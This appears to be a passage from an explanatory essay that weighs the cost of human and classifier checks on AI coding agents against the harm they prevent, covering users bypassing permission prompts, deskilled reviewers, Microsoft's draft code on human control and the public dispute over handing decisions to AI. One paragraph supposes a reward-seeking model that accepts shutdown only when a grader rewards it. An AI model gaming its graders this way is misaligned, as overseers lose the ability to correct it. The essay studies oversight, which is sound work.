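Checks take people's time and delay the agent's work. Contained designs such as FIDES also leave some useful tasks undone. According to Vorwerck, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. Delays matter more as capabilities grow, because an agent that waits all night for an approval might otherwise have done several days' worth of work.

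Users who find a safeguard too slow often switch it off. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. The share of users with standing rules that allow shell commands was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Some of the 25% may be harmless, since the sessions may run in tightly isolated containers that hold nothing valuable. But Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks during ordinary work.

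If a check has a catch rate of *q* but a share *s* of risky work bypasses it, its real catch rate is only (1 − *s*) × *q*. A stricter safeguard can therefore catch less than a lenient one if users bypass it more often. The first stage of Anthropic's March classifier alone would have caught 93% of real overreach, compared with 83% for both stages, but it would have interrupted users far more often. If the extra interruptions had led users to switch it off for just 11% of their risky work, the gain would have disappeared.

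A company could forbid the workarounds, but the delays that led to them would remain. At Nuro, engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them altogether. Before auto mode existed, Zhou wrote a script there that sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. This was a better compromise because a person still reviewed sensitive actions, and engineers lost most of their reason to avoid the check.

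### What trust costs

The obvious drawback of trusting a model is the harm that gets through. In the invented example, a classifier that catches 89% of harmful commands leaves an expected loss of $0.55 per command, or $11,000 over 20,000 commands. A company can often accept that loss. Some other drawbacks are harder to measure in dollars because they build up slowly.

One drawback is that a company can come to depend on AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. A company that works this way could hardly return to writing all its code by hand while it investigated a suspicious model.

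People may also lose the skill to supervise. Someone who no longer writes code will probably get worse at finding faults in it, although it is hard to say how quickly. Once a reviewer's catch rate falls below 10% in the example, a company that applies the inequality mechanically will drop the review. The reviewer then gets even less practice, and the company no longer learns whether *p* has risen. The product *p* × *q* × *L* leaves out the value of reviews as practice and as measurement. The 30 random audits a year that the photo editor's team considered would preserve some of both for 15 hours of work.

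Managers are likely to underestimate the harm from serious incidents and lost skill. They hear about delays and approval prompts every day, but a serious incident may happen only once in several years, and lost skill isn't recorded as an expense. As models improve, delays hold back more useful work and incidents become less frequent, so managers are more tempted to remove checks, even where the possible loss has also grown.

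### Control above capability

Some people think that certain decisions should stay with humans whatever the result of a calculation like this. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026 for the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if the only way to finish is to work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft means the draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

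Under a strict ranking, no amount of extra work can compensate for a loss of control. This is sensible if the loss might be permanent, because every other estimate in the inequality depends on people being around to notice and correct mistakes. In everyday work, the ranking usually does little harm. If the photo editor's test server breaks down at night, an agent that follows the code reports that it can't test the updates, and the updates wait until morning. The harm could be much greater if a badly written rule stopped an agent from repairing a hospital's network.

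Microsoft intends to train models to follow this ranking, but a reward-seeking model might accept shutdown only when it expects a grader to reward it for doing so. Controls outside the model are therefore still necessary.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives disagreed publicly about whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for human control. An Anthropic spokesperson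 replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

People who favor handing over some decisions often use self-driving cars as their example. They say people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a system makes a harmful decision once in 1,000 times, and its supervisor catches half of those errors but wrongly overrules 1% of the good decisions. In every 2,000 decisions, the supervisor prevents one error and introduces about twenty. Overruling a coding agent usually just wastes time, but overruling a good driver or a correct diagnosis can injure someone, so human supervision may eventually do more harm than good in some jobs.

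This argument needs a measure of harm that everyone accepts and enough cases to count. Car crashes provide both, but there is no similar count for whether an economy distributes its resources fairly. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said the coverage had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, even where dropping that requirement would be more efficient. He also wants automation to slow or stop in some cases, including when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough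 human supervision.

Amodei accused rival executives of talking about human control without substantially changing what their companies build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Castro observes that Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's. The two sides seem to disagree more about whose products would let people keep control of decisions than about which decisions people should keep.

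The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but much work falls between the two. If a benefits agency lets a model decide every claim, each decision is a task, but together the decisions determine how the law works in practice. It matters a great deal whether officials can still change the rules the model applies and take the work back. They could lose that ability by coming to depend on the model and losing the skills to do the work themselves, even if no one votes to hand over power.

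### Where checking will stay expensive

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what the models can do.

METR's new tests give some support to the idea that models lag on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard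 for an employee. But METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the lag may be temporary.

While it lasts, the gap affects every term of the inequality except *L*. On a task with checkable answers, such as speeding up a program without changing its output, a model is more likely to be right, and software can catch many of its errors at little expense. On an open-ended task, such as deciding which features the photo editor's customers need, the model is weaker and an expert has to spend time checking its work. The expert may also be wrong, and the company might not find out for a year. A company that raises an agent's trust level for both kinds of work because the agent did well on the first would remove checks where they are most useful.

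Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. For a single company, this might mean backups the agent can't reach and staff who can keep the business running while the agent is off. These measures reduce *L* whether the harm comes from a mistake, an attack or a badly trained model, and the company doesn't need to estimate *p* before paying for them.
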